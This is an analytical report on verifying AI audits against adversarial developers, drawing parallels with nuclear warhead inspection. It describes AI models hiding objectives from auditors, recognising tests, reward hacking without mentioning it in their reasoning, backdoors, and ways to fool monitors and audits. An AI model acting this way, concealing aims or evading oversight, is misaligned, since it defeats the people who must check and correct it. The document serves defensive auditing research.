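Inspectors with the least access could only look at the weapons and the material that came out of them, and 49% of their calls were correct. Calling every item real would have been correct 56% of the time. Inspectors with the most access, which included X-ray plates of the weapons, got 81% right. But that access also exposed 112 classified items, compared with 34 at the lowest level.

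The inspectors also used the host's laboratories to analyse uranium and plutonium from the weapons. In 187 of 504 operations, the staff secretly swapped the material or tampered with the equipment. The inspectors caught seven of these, mostly because equipment malfunctioned or a technician made a mistake. A final team of experienced laboratory scientists caught none. The agency recommended that inspectors analyse samples only in a laboratory they completely control, which AI auditors rarely have.

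### Attributes and templates

Later methods use the radiation that a warhead gives off. One of the two main kinds, the attribute test, checks whether an object has certain agreed properties. A system built in Russia with American support tested whether an object contained plutonium, whether it held more than 2 kilograms, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. Many objects could pass, including a suitable lump of plutonium that had never been in a warhead.

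A template test compares the object's radiation with that of a reference warhead known to be real. Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, note that an American system called TRIS does this with only 16 numbers, each a count of gamma rays in one energy range. The Pantex weapons plant in Texas has used a forerunner of TRIS since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in closed containers.

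Yan and Glaser report that experts generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes, but a template is useless if the reference warhead is a fake. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests that inspectors could visit a randomly chosen launch site unannounced and take a warhead from a missile on active duty. A country is unlikely to put decoys on the missiles it relies on. The two sides would then have to store the template so that neither could read or change it alone.

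Even a good measurement still needs a trustworthy reference. In 1989 American scientists ran a radiation detector for about 20 minutes, about 70 centimetres from the centre of a warhead on the Soviet cruiser Slava. It clearly detected uranium-235 and plutonium-239, but *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012) mentions later suggestions that the object was not a warhead.

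Most AI evaluations resemble attribute tests, because they check whether a model has certain properties and many different models could pass. Comparing the audited model with the one in use is a template test. As with the missiles, the auditor could take the reference from a randomly chosen server while it is answering customers.

### Who builds the measuring device

The raw radiation data would reveal a lot about a warhead's design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, analyses it internally and displays only pass or fail. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes why each side distrusts such a device. The host worries that it will leak data to the inspectors, while the inspectors worry that it contains a hidden switch that lets the host fake a pass.

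Each side would therefore like to build the device, or at least take it apart. But the inspectors would most like to examine it after it has measured a warhead, and by then the host has reason to fear that it contains secrets. Britain and the United States ran into this conflict in a 2011 exercise, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Experts at a 2014 workshop then discussed developing equipment jointly, so that both sides could check it from the design stage. Britain and Norway had already tried something similar, agreeing on a design and then building one prototype in each country in 2009 (UK government, 2012).

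The British and American trials ran from 2000 to 2015 and included measurements on real warheads and components. The two countries could do this because they already share nuclear secrets, so a device that leaked information would not have caused a disaster. They found that no single technology could confirm every attribute a country might declare, but a combination could be very robust.

Kütt and Glaser concluded that thirty years of research had not produced a warhead inspection device that both sides would accept. They tried to make the electronics simple enough to check by using an Apple IIe computer, whose processor dates from the 1970s and has about 4,200 transistors. Nobody designing a chip then could have planned to cheat at an inspection decades later. Their prototype sorted gamma rays into 12 energy ranges and reliably distinguished two slightly different radioactive sources in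 two to three minutes.

Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, went further and used no digital electronics. Their device has about 500 ordinary components, only 15 of which handle the sensitive signal, and it could distinguish highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. They say someone could still tamper with a component during manufacture or shipping, and they leave treaty negotiators to decide where the parts should come from.

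AI auditors can't simplify their equipment in this way, because running a large model takes chips with billions of transistors. But they have one advantage over nuclear inspectors, because the chips usually come from a company that is neither the developer nor the auditor.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard case

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena that differed from the one it released. The entry's name included "Experimental", but heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out the lack of any notice that the results did not apply to the freely available model. The article adds that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models.

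Many users assumed that the two were the same. They noticed the difference because the public model's answers lacked the leaderboard version's expressive style and emojis, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters. LMArena also added the public version to the leaderboard, where it scored below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (AINews).

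LMArena said it was updating its policies to support "fair, reproducible evaluations", but its statement didn't mention any technical check that an entry matches the released model. Even with a perfect check, a company could test many variants and release the one that scored best, so the entry would match the product but its score would be inflated by the selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before the Llama 4 release, and that a few companies could test many variants and withdraw scores they didn't like.

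### Comparing hashes

The most direct way to check for a substitution is to compare cryptographic hashes of the weights. Meta published the weights of the released model, so anyone could compute their hash. If LMArena had held the weights of the leaderboard entry, it could have compared the two hashes in minutes.

With a closed model, the auditor must also know that the hash came from the weights in use, because a developer could hash the audited weights and serve customers from a different set. The auditor needs to compute the hash on the machine that serves customers, or have hardware it trusts compute it there.

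Honest developers also serve versions that don't exactly match the audited model. They often round the weights to fewer digits to save memory, which is called quantisation and gives the file a completely different hash. The auditor therefore needs a list of every version in use and evidence of how each one was made from the audited model. If the rounding procedure always gives the same result, the auditor can repeat it and check that the output has the same hash as the version in use.

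A matching hash shows that the weights in use are the ones that were audited, but it doesn't show that they are safe. A model that behaves well only during audits, as Volkswagen's cars did during emissions tests, would still pass the hash check.

### Attested audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system that connects the audit to the model customers use. It has three steps, all inside secure enclaves:

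1. If the full model is too large, an enclave quantises it and signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions.
2. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the tests and signs a statement containing the hash of the model, the hash of the tests and the result. This goes into a public log.
3. When the model goes into use, another enclave checks its hash against the log and refuses to run anything else. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

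The enclave trials so far have mostly focused on the second step. The third step lets a customer check that a reply came from the audited model.

The design has six security goals. Anyone should be able to verify which model the enclave ran, which audit it ran, and which model produced a given reply. The weights and test questions should stay secret. The enclave's software and build instructions should be public so outsiders can rebuild it. Each session should start with empty memory so nothing carries over between users. The design is meant to withstand attackers who intercept network traffic and those who control the machine itself.

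Schnabl and colleagues tested a prototype on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The prototype was very slow because Amazon's enclaves ran only on ordinary processors, not AI chips.

| Measurement | Enclave, ordinary processor | No enclave, ordinary processor | No enclave, AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of the weights | 4-bit | 4-bit | 16-bit |
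| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Rate of toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper gives the enclave's cost as 21.7 times that of an AI chip, but the prices in its table put it at about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from the slow processor. The enclave alone roughly doubles the cost, mainly because it needs a larger rented machine. Schnabl and colleagues expected AI chips with enclave support to reduce the overhead to about five times. In the 2026 test on GLM-5.1, the slowdown was about a third, even while the model's internals were being read, so overhead is no longer a strong argument against attested audits.

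The drop in accuracy is a more lasting concern, because it shows that a quantised model can behave noticeably differently from the original. The design treats an audit of the quantised model as a good approximation of an audit of the original, but an adversarial developer could try to train a model whose bad behaviour disappears when the weights are rounded. Auditing each version that customers receive is safer.

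Everyone must also trust the hardware maker, which in the prototype was Amazon. The parties could repeat the audit on several makers' hardware and each rely on the result from the maker it trusts, but then a flaw in any one of the enclaves could expose the secrets.

The developer could also run other servers outside the enclaves. Replies from those servers would have no signed statement, so the system works only if customers or auditors insist on seeing one. An auditor could open ordinary accounts and check the statements it receives.

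### Comparing the answers

If the developer won't serve its model from enclaves, an auditor can instead send the same prompts to the audited copy and the public service and compare the answers. The users who noticed the missing emojis did this informally.

A single pair of answers proves little, because models usually choose their words partly at random. The auditor has to compare how often each answer appears. Kütt and Glaser's warhead test uses a standard formula that also works here:

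χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T

For each possible answer, T is the count expected from the reference and M is the count observed. Σ means adding the results for all the answers.

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour. From a very large number of trials, the auditor knows that the audited model says blue 50% of the time, green 30% and something else 20%. In 1,000 tries, the public service says blue 440 times, green 330 times and something else 230 times. Then

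χ² = 60²/500 + 30²/300 + 30²/200 = 7.2 + 3 + 4.5 = 14.7.

If the two models were identical, a value this high would occur less than once in a thousand such tests. The auditor would have good reason to ask the developer for an explanation.

A difference between the audited model's outputs and those of the public service could have an innocent explanation. The public service may use different settings for randomness or add instructions that the auditor left out, and different chips may round numbers slightly differently. The auditor and the developer should therefore agree beforehand on the settings and on how large a difference is acceptable. Kütt and Glaser make the same recommendation for warheads, which vary with age and manufacturing.

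This method's great advantage is that the auditor needs no cooperation from the developer once it has the reference answers. But the auditor's queries must look like ordinary use. A match is also weak evidence about rare behaviour. If the served model behaves differently in one conversation out of 10,000, an auditor needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it even once, and might not notice anything odd even then.

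### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Yan and Glaser describe a physical version for warheads, proposed by researchers at Princeton. The host first secretly loads a set of detectors with the negative of the image that a real warhead would produce. Neutrons then pass through the inspected object and leave its image on the detectors. If the object is real, the image and the negative cancel out and the inspector sees a blank. The inspector can discourage the host from loading an incorrect negative by choosing at random which detectors to use on a reference warhead.

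The version for AI models is purely mathematical, so nobody has to trust a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which, like a hash, reveals nothing useful about the weights but prevents the developer from changing them later. When the model answers a prompt, the developer also computes a proof that the committed weights produce that answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

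The drawback is that the proofs take a long time to compute. In June 2025, Schnabl and colleagues described an existing system of this kind as orders of magnitude slower than their enclaves. If a proof takes 1,000 times as long as the answer, an answer that takes 10 seconds needs a proof that takes nearly three hours. These systems may well have become faster since, but they would have to become enormously faster before a developer could prove every reply to every customer.

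An auditor could use far fewer proofs by collecting replies through ordinary accounts and asking the developer to prove that the audited model produced 300 of them, picked at random. As with intervals in a training record, this gives about a 95% chance of exposing the developer if another model produced 1% of the replies. At three hours each, the 300 proofs would take 900 hours of computing, which the developer could spread over many machines.

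As with a hash, the proof doesn't show that the committed weights are safe.

### Changes while the model is running

The answers a customer receives depend on more than the model's weights. Developers add a system prompt (instructions that the customer usually doesn't see) and filters that block some requests or answers. They can also change the model's behaviour for particular requests.

Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* describes how Anthropic planned to make its model Fable give some users worse answers without telling them. The terms of service prohibited using Fable to develop frontier language models, as Anthropic noted in the system card (a document describing the model) it published on 9 June 2026. If a classifier detected such use, Fable's answers would be made worse. After a public outcry, Anthropic changed the system so that these requests visibly go to another model,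 Opus 4.8.

The system card listed three ways Anthropic could degrade the answers: altering the prompt, adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations (a steering vector), or fine-tuning the model by training a small set of extra weights. None of these has to change the original weights, so the hash of those weights could still match the audited model's.

Anthropic publicly described the plan in its own document, but a user couldn't have seen it happening. Forethought points out that another developer might not disclose such a change. Such a change would be easier to hide than a change in training, because the developer could switch it on or off quickly and apply it to a small group of users, or even one person.

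The methods above differ in whether they would notice.

| Method | What a match proves | Whom or what the auditor must trust | Would it notice a changed prompt or a steering vector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | The two files are identical | Whoever computed the hash | No |
| Attested audit | The named tests ran on the named weights and gave this result | The chip maker and the enclave software | Only if the signed statement covers the prompt and all the code that affects answers |
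| Comparison of answers | The answers look alike on the prompts tried | Its own ability to pass as a customer | Yes, if the change affects those prompts and that account |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this answer | The mathematics and the proof software | Only if the proof covers the whole calculation and the full prompt |

An auditor should therefore ask the developer to declare everything that affects an answer, including system prompts, filters, extra weights and the rules for choosing which model handles a request. An enclave can then hash all of it together. Developers change prompts and filters much more often than weights, so the public log would need frequent new entries, and someone would have to check whether each change mattered. The auditor would also have to be able to read the code to check for hidden rules that treat some users differently.

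Forethought proposes that companies publish a "system spec" describing how the whole product, not only the model, should behave. It also wants them to pledge not to use undisclosed changes of this kind. A pledge wouldn't stop a dishonest developer, but it would give employees who found a hidden change a clear violation to report. If the change affected only a handful of users, such a report might be the auditor's only way to learn of it.

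## What a model's internals can show when the developer shaped them

An auditor that has confirmed it has the right weights still doesn't know how the model will behave in untested situations. Interpretability tools are supposed to help with that, but researchers mostly developed them on models that nobody had rigged. An adversarial developer may have spent months adjusting the numbers these tools analyze.

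### The main tools

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. Suppose an auditor wants to know when a model recognises a test. The auditor writes pairs of prompts that are alike except that one looks like a test and the other like ordinary use, and records the activations for each. A program then looks for a weighted sum that comes out high for the test prompts and low for the others:

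score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ to aₙ are the activations at one layer, often several thousand numbers, and w₁ to wₙ are the multipliers the program has learned. A score above a threshold on a new prompt counts as a detection. A lower threshold catches more cases but causes more false alarms.

A probe can only look for something the auditor has already thought of. Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended. A single activation rarely stands for a single idea, so a sparse autoencoder re-expresses a whole layer as a combination of many thousands of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers train it on a large number of recorded activations to keep this quantity small:

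(error in rebuilding the activations from the features)² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

The error term discourages the autoencoder from discarding information, and a larger λ makes it use fewer features. A person or another model interprets a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

Both tools show only that a pattern of activations occurs together with a behaviour. Steering tests whether the pattern causes the behaviour. The auditor adds or removes the pattern while the model runs and checks whether the answers change.

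An auditor can also search the training data. Semantic search ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, so it can find relevant ones that use different words. This can explain what the other tools find in the model's internals, though the search itself doesn't examine them.

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations, and examples that the auditor has labelled | A score for one chosen property | The examples also differ in some other way, or real cases look different inside the model |
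| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large and varied body of text | A list of active features with descriptions | The hidden aim has no feature of its own, or its feature has a misleading description |
| Steering | A prompt, and a pattern to add or remove | A change in the model's behaviour | The intervention damages the model in general, so the new behaviour is a side effect |
| Training-data search | A query and the training data | The documents closest to the query | The developer left out or disguised the documents that matter |

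### Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) is the fullest public account of people using these tools on a model with a planted aim. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second AI that scores their answers in place of a human judge. Anthropic's red team, which planted the aim, invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. One was giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even an omelette.

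The red team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing all 52 errors, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new errors that the researchers introduced during testing. These behaviours have nothing in common except that the model had learned that reward models score them highly. The researchers were therefore confident that the model was pursuing high scores in general and hadn't just learned 47 separate habits. At first the model readily admitted that it was pursuing high scores, so they also trained it never to admit this.

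Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the red team had trained it. Three received a representative sample of its training data, and the fourth received none. After a period of open investigation, each team was told one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours with the same cause.

The three teams with training data got the right answer, and the team without it failed. The successful teams worked with several kinds of evidence:

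- In conversation the model gave many odd answers, such as a sushi recipe with chocolate. When asked why, it said vaguely that chocolate added depth of flavour.
- Asked to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy.
- When auditors wrote the opening of its answer to look like private notes, it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.
- Sparse autoencoders linked the odd behaviour to training documents about errors in reward models.

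Finding those documents was the key step, because a team that had them could read the full list of errors or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. The best team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked through the features that became active, and found one that was most active on the incriminating documents.

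Anthropic later ran a semantic search of the training data with the same sentence and found the documents equally well. The search worked because the sentence and the documents were both about AI systems behaving badly. The autoencoder's result therefore does not show that it had extracted knowledge the model was withholding.

Autoencoders did better when the auditor started from a symptom. Searching the training data with the chocolate omelette recipe returns only more recipes, but the features active while the model writes that recipe include some about reward model errors. Switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is good evidence because it connects a behaviour to a cause inside the model, and then to the training documents the model learned it from.

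In later work on the same model, Anthropic had it write both sides of a conversation. The red team had trained the assistant side to keep the secret but hadn't trained the user side. Playing the user, the model eventually wrote a question directly about the reason for its behaviour.

Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from one experiment with four teams, and says that a real model's faults may not trace back to a small, tidy set of documents. A more basic problem for auditing an adversarial developer is that the red team supplied an honest sample of the data. A developer with something to hide would first remove the documents behind the fault, leaving every auditor in the same position as the team that failed.

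The auditors also knew that something was wrong with the model, and were eventually told one of the symptoms. The game didn't include a clean model, so we can't tell from it how often the same teams would have wrongly reported a hidden aim in a model that had none.

### Models that recognise tests

When researchers plant an aim in a model, they can check the auditors' answer against it. Production models have no known answer to check against, so results are harder to interpret. Much of the work on production models is about evaluation awareness.

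The 6.5% figure for unspoken evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview came from probes that Anthropic built from contrasting sets of prompts, together with a tool that puts activations into words. Apollo Research describes a more recent result from natural language autoencoders, which also turn activations into written explanations. The explanations contained signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although the model's own writing contained none. The two figures come from different methods, and neither has been checked against a known true rate, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the earlier tools missed more than half the cases.

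Anthropic also used steering to suppress the patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour became more common. This suggests that ordinary tests had made those models look somewhat better than they were. An auditor repeating the experiment should also suppress an unrelated pattern of the same strength. If misaligned behaviour rises just as much, the intervention may simply be making the model worse in general.

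This tool lets an auditor run a test while interfering with the model's ability to recognize that it is being tested. A similar tool would have helped the regulators who tested Volkswagen's cars, which detected official emissions tests and reduced their emissions during them. But here the developer built the tool, used it to look for problems in its own model and published what it found.

### When the developer knows the tools

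Most interpretability methods are public, so a developer can run them before the auditor arrives and see whether they find anything, much as Volkswagen could run the official emissions test in its own lab. A tool's record on models whose developers hadn't prepared for it is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform when a developer has.

*Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (Daniels, Moodley and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier trials of auditing methods rarely included an opponent who knew how the methods worked. Anthropic's red team, for example, had trained its model to keep quiet in conversation but hadn't prepared it for sparse autoencoders. The paper tested two models with planted secrets and found that models can be made to mislead internal tests as well as behavioural ones, so that the auditor confidently reaches a wrong conclusion.

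Apollo Research may still be right that signals in the activations are harder to suppress than outputs, but an auditor can no longer assume that the developer can't alter those signals. But the experiment evaluated each test separately. Daniels and colleagues expect that an auditor who combined many questions and several methods would be harder to mislead, because a false story would have to stay consistent across all of them.

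### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

Better tools should help, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can do. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount. The bank won't discover this by testing the model's accuracy on past applications, however many it uses.

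There are really two results, and they differ a lot in strength.

| | Auditor can only query the model | Auditor has the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Two simple types: random Fourier features, and networks with a single hidden layer |
| What the auditor can't feasibly do | Find even one input on which the original and the backdoored version differ | Tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one |
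| What the proof assumes | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems about lattices, or about structure hidden in random data, are too hard to solve |

"Feasibly" means with an efficient algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The theorem implies that detection would be about as hard as breaking the cryptography, but it doesn't rule out detection by someone with unlimited time.

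The assumption about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, had a serious test in November 2026, when Anthropic shared new mathematical results on lattice cryptography with several cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes a quantum attack, still far from practical, on lattices with extra algebraic structure. The backdoor theorem relies on lattices without that structure, and CIRG thinks the new results strengthen the case for their security. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, remains confident in its post-quantum standards.

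If the assumptions hold, no efficient test can reliably determine whether any given model has a backdoor. An auditor who examines a model's weights and reports that it has no backdoor is claiming more than any such examination can support.

An auditor could train the model a little more to try to destroy a backdoor without having to find it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that query-only backdoors can survive this, but they leave open whether the others can.

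The theorem limits auditors less than its title suggests. The proof for an auditor who has the weights doesn't cover the large networks behind chatbots, though this doesn't guarantee that those networks are safe. The theorem also concerns behaviour triggered by a secret key. People without the key will almost never trigger it, so the danger comes from whoever holds the key. A model that deceives ordinary users in pursuit of some aim doesn't need a key, so the theorem doesn't show that auditors would fail to detect it.

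Verifying the training is the most promising way around the theorem. In the stronger result, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and controls only the random numbers that training starts from. This weakens the proofs of training described earlier, because an auditor who repeated such a run from the developer's records would get exactly the same weights, and the recorded random numbers would look random. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor supply those numbers, or that several parties generate them jointly so that one honest participant is enough.

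That has to be arranged before training begins, and it works best when the trainer supplies only computing power for a standard recipe. They consider it much harder when the trainer also supplies the expertise, as every frontier developer does.

### Backdoors that an auditor can reconstruct

A developer could also plant a backdoor in a more ordinary way, by training on examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted response. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that backdoors planted only through the labels on such examples can't have cryptographic protection.

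If a developer can use 10,000 labelled examples to teach a model which inputs are triggers, an auditor with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the developer can't teach it to the model this way either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret rule was simple, the models learned to separate triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and an auditor given equally many examples reconstructed the rule with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule was chosen to be very hard to learn, both the models and the auditor stayed at about 50%, no better than chance. The auditor's accuracy was also close to the models' on three types of backdoor from earlier research, averaging 80–88% compared with 79–90% for the models.

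This is useful after an incident, when investigators may have examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, but in a routine audit there may be none. An existing search tool that needs only the model found good enough examples for simpler triggers but usually failed on the most complex ones. Kaneko also says that reconstructing a backdoor is a separate problem from detecting one. The result doesn't apply to backdoors inserted in other ways, such as direct changes to the weights, which a developer is well placed to make.

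### A training accident at Google

A model's internals or written reasoning can become misleading without anyone intending it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means getting a high score without properly doing the task. The run was small and was not part of training any production model.

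*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage reporting that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning, fell by 61% while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

An auditor who had only the written reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown. If the 26% rise in the solutions reflects 26% more shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of shortcuts the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46.

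Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly level in that run, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

That policy is sensible, but it may not be enough. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing a task and a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose that following the rules earns 0.6 on average, breaking them earns 1, and getting caught costs 2. If the monitor catches 10% of violations, breaking the rules earns

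1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8,

so training favours it. A monitor that catches 30% brings this down to 0.4, and training then favours following the rules. But more training can also make the agent better at avoiding the monitor, which lowers the catch rate again.

Baum argues that a similar incentive can favour self-serving reasoning even when nobody grades the reasoning. The argument is theoretical, and Baum doesn't measure how often this happens. Still, an auditor who finds a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its actions shouldn't assume that the developer arranged it.

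### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor thinks there's a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim. The auditor's test catches 80% of models that have one, and raises a false alarm on 5% of those that don't. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have a hidden aim and the test misses 20 of them. Of the 900 without one, it correctly clears 855. The probability that a model has a hidden aim despite a clean result is therefore

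20 / (20 + 855) = 2.3%.

That's a good return on one test. But suppose the developer has prepared the model, and the test now catches only 10% of hidden aims. It misses 90 of the 100, and the probability becomes

90 / (90 + 855) = 9.5%.

The auditor has done the same work and received the same clean result, but has learned almost nothing. If the catch rate fell to 5%, the same as the false alarm rate, a clean result would leave the probability unchanged at 10%.

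The auditor won't know whether the developer has prepared the model. Developers with a hidden aim have the most reason to prepare it, so the catch rate is likely to fall in the cases the audit is meant to catch. If half of these developers have prepared their models, the average catch rate is 45% and the probability of a hidden aim after a clean result is 6.0%.

| Tests used | Hidden aims caught | False alarms | Probability of a hidden aim after a clean result |
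|---|---|---|---|
| One test, developer not prepared | 80% | 5% | 2.3% |
| One test, half of guilty developers prepared | 45% | 5% | 6.0% |
| One test, developer prepared | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |
| Two independent tests, developer prepared for neither | 96% | 9.75% | 0.5% |
| Two independent tests, developer prepared for one | 82% | 9.75% | 2.2% |

Two tests together give a clean result if neither finds anything, and a false alarm if at least one flags a problem that isn't there. Repeating the test the developer prepared for would add very little, because it would probably fail for the same reason every time.

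An alarm is also weaker evidence if the catch rate is low. An alarm from the original test raises the probability from 10% to 64%, but with a catch rate of 10%, it rises only to 18%. Still, an alarm gives the auditor something specific to follow up, which a clean result doesn't. The auditor can use steering to test for a cause or look for the training documents behind the alarm.

### Remedies

An auditor can keep its exact probes, prompts and autoencoders secret, so that the developer can prepare only for what it has read about or can guess. UNSCOM stopped telling Iraq everything it knew for a similar reason. But outsiders can't check a secret test for mistakes, and a developer that fails one will reasonably want to see it. The auditor could have a second auditor review the test, and publish a hash of the test before running it to prove that it wasn't invented after the results were seen.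 Once the developer has seen a test, the auditor should probably assume that it won't work on that developer again.

A sealed copy of the weights would also help here, because a developer can't prepare for a test that nobody has invented yet.

The table above shows a large benefit from using several tools only because the calculation treats them as independent. A probe and a sparse autoencoder both read activations, so whatever causes an error in one may cause an error in the other. It makes more sense to combine an internal test with a different kind of evidence, such as the training data, conversations through ordinary customer accounts or interviews with staff. More tools also mean more false alarms. With two tests, nearly 10% of innocent models set off at least one, and someone has to investigate each alarm fairly.

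An auditor can compare the final model with earlier checkpoints. If the developer adjusted the model late in training to pass inspection, checkpoints from before then won't contain the adjustment. The auditor could run the same probe on every checkpoint. If the internal signal for evaluation awareness falls sharply between two checkpoints while the model's behaviour hardly changes, the developer should have to explain what it did in between. The explanation may be innocent, because a model's internal patterns shift during training and a probe built on one checkpoint often works less well on another. Comparing checkpoints doesn't help if the developer shaped the model from the start, and the auditor needs a contractual right to see them.

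An auditor with the right to retrain a copy of the model can test whether the model is withholding a dangerous skill it seems to lack. The auditor trains the copy on a modest number of worked examples. A model that was only withholding the skill should need far fewer than one that lacks it. The auditor should give the same examples to an early checkpoint or a comparable model, to check that the training didn't teach the skill from scratch. Retraining can also make the copy answer questions about itself more openly, though the auditor then has to check that the retraining didn't simply teach it what to say. Some backdoors survive further training, so finding nothing this way doesn't prove that nothing is hidden.

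Somebody has to run blind trials to measure the auditor's catch rate, since none of these remedies does so. In these trials, auditors examine a mix of clean models and models with planted faults without knowing which are which. The clean models are needed because an auditor who called every model faulty would otherwise get a perfect score. The 1967 weapons trial mixed real and fake items in the same way. The people who plant the faults should know the auditor's usual methods and try to beat them, because a catch rate measured against an unprepared opponent doesn't apply to an adversarial developer.

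Such trials would have to be much larger than anything Anthropic tried in 2025. If auditors catch 16 of 20 planted faults, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. They would have to examine 59 clean models without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that their false alarm rate is below 5%.

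## The terms on which auditors enter a company

An auditor can compare checkpoints or retrain a copy of a model only if the developer agrees. So far, developers have granted these rights by contract, one audit at a time. The same contracts specify whom the auditor may talk to, what it may publish and who pays its costs. A developer with something to hide may therefore find it easier to negotiate a weak audit than to tamper with the model, and negotiating would not expose it to an accusation of fraud.

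Outside evaluators get the deepest access through embedded assessments, in which they work inside the company with access like that of employees. Charnock and colleagues described how these could work in a paper dated 21 September 2026. Evaluators would see what the company shows its own risk assessors, or its senior alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend.

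Evaluators could work remotely, but Charnock and colleagues prefer that they work at the developer's offices, partly because security is stronger there. Evaluators on site can also compare what the developer told them with what they see, which makes omissions easier to spot. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production, where the law gives them the right to enter.

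### Seven questions to settle beforehand

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and its evaluators should settle before work begins. The researchers mostly have cooperative developers in mind, so the last column of this table is an inference about what a deceptive developer would want.

| Question | Options | Recommendation | What an adversarial developer would prefer |
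|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Monitoring of the company's own AI agents; limits on what those agents can do; whether models have unintended aims | At least all three | One area that it has already cleaned up |
| Sources of information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with a reason for every refusal | Documents it wrote itself |
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous | Fixed and short |
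| Timing | At the developer's discretion, periodic, after an event, or unannounced | Continuous, with targeted investigations after serious incidents | At its own discretion |
| Terms | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agreed in advance | Vague on access, strict on confidentiality, with a way out |
| Publication | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | Detailed reports at least every quarter | A statement that the review took place |
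| Escalation | Nobody, a senior employee, the board or another oversight body, or a government | Senior employee, then the board, and eventually government for the worst cases | A senior employee who already knows |

An adversarial developer wants credit for being audited, so it would gain little from keeping the audit entirely secret. It can get that credit by announcing only that experts spent some weeks at the company, without disclosing what they found.

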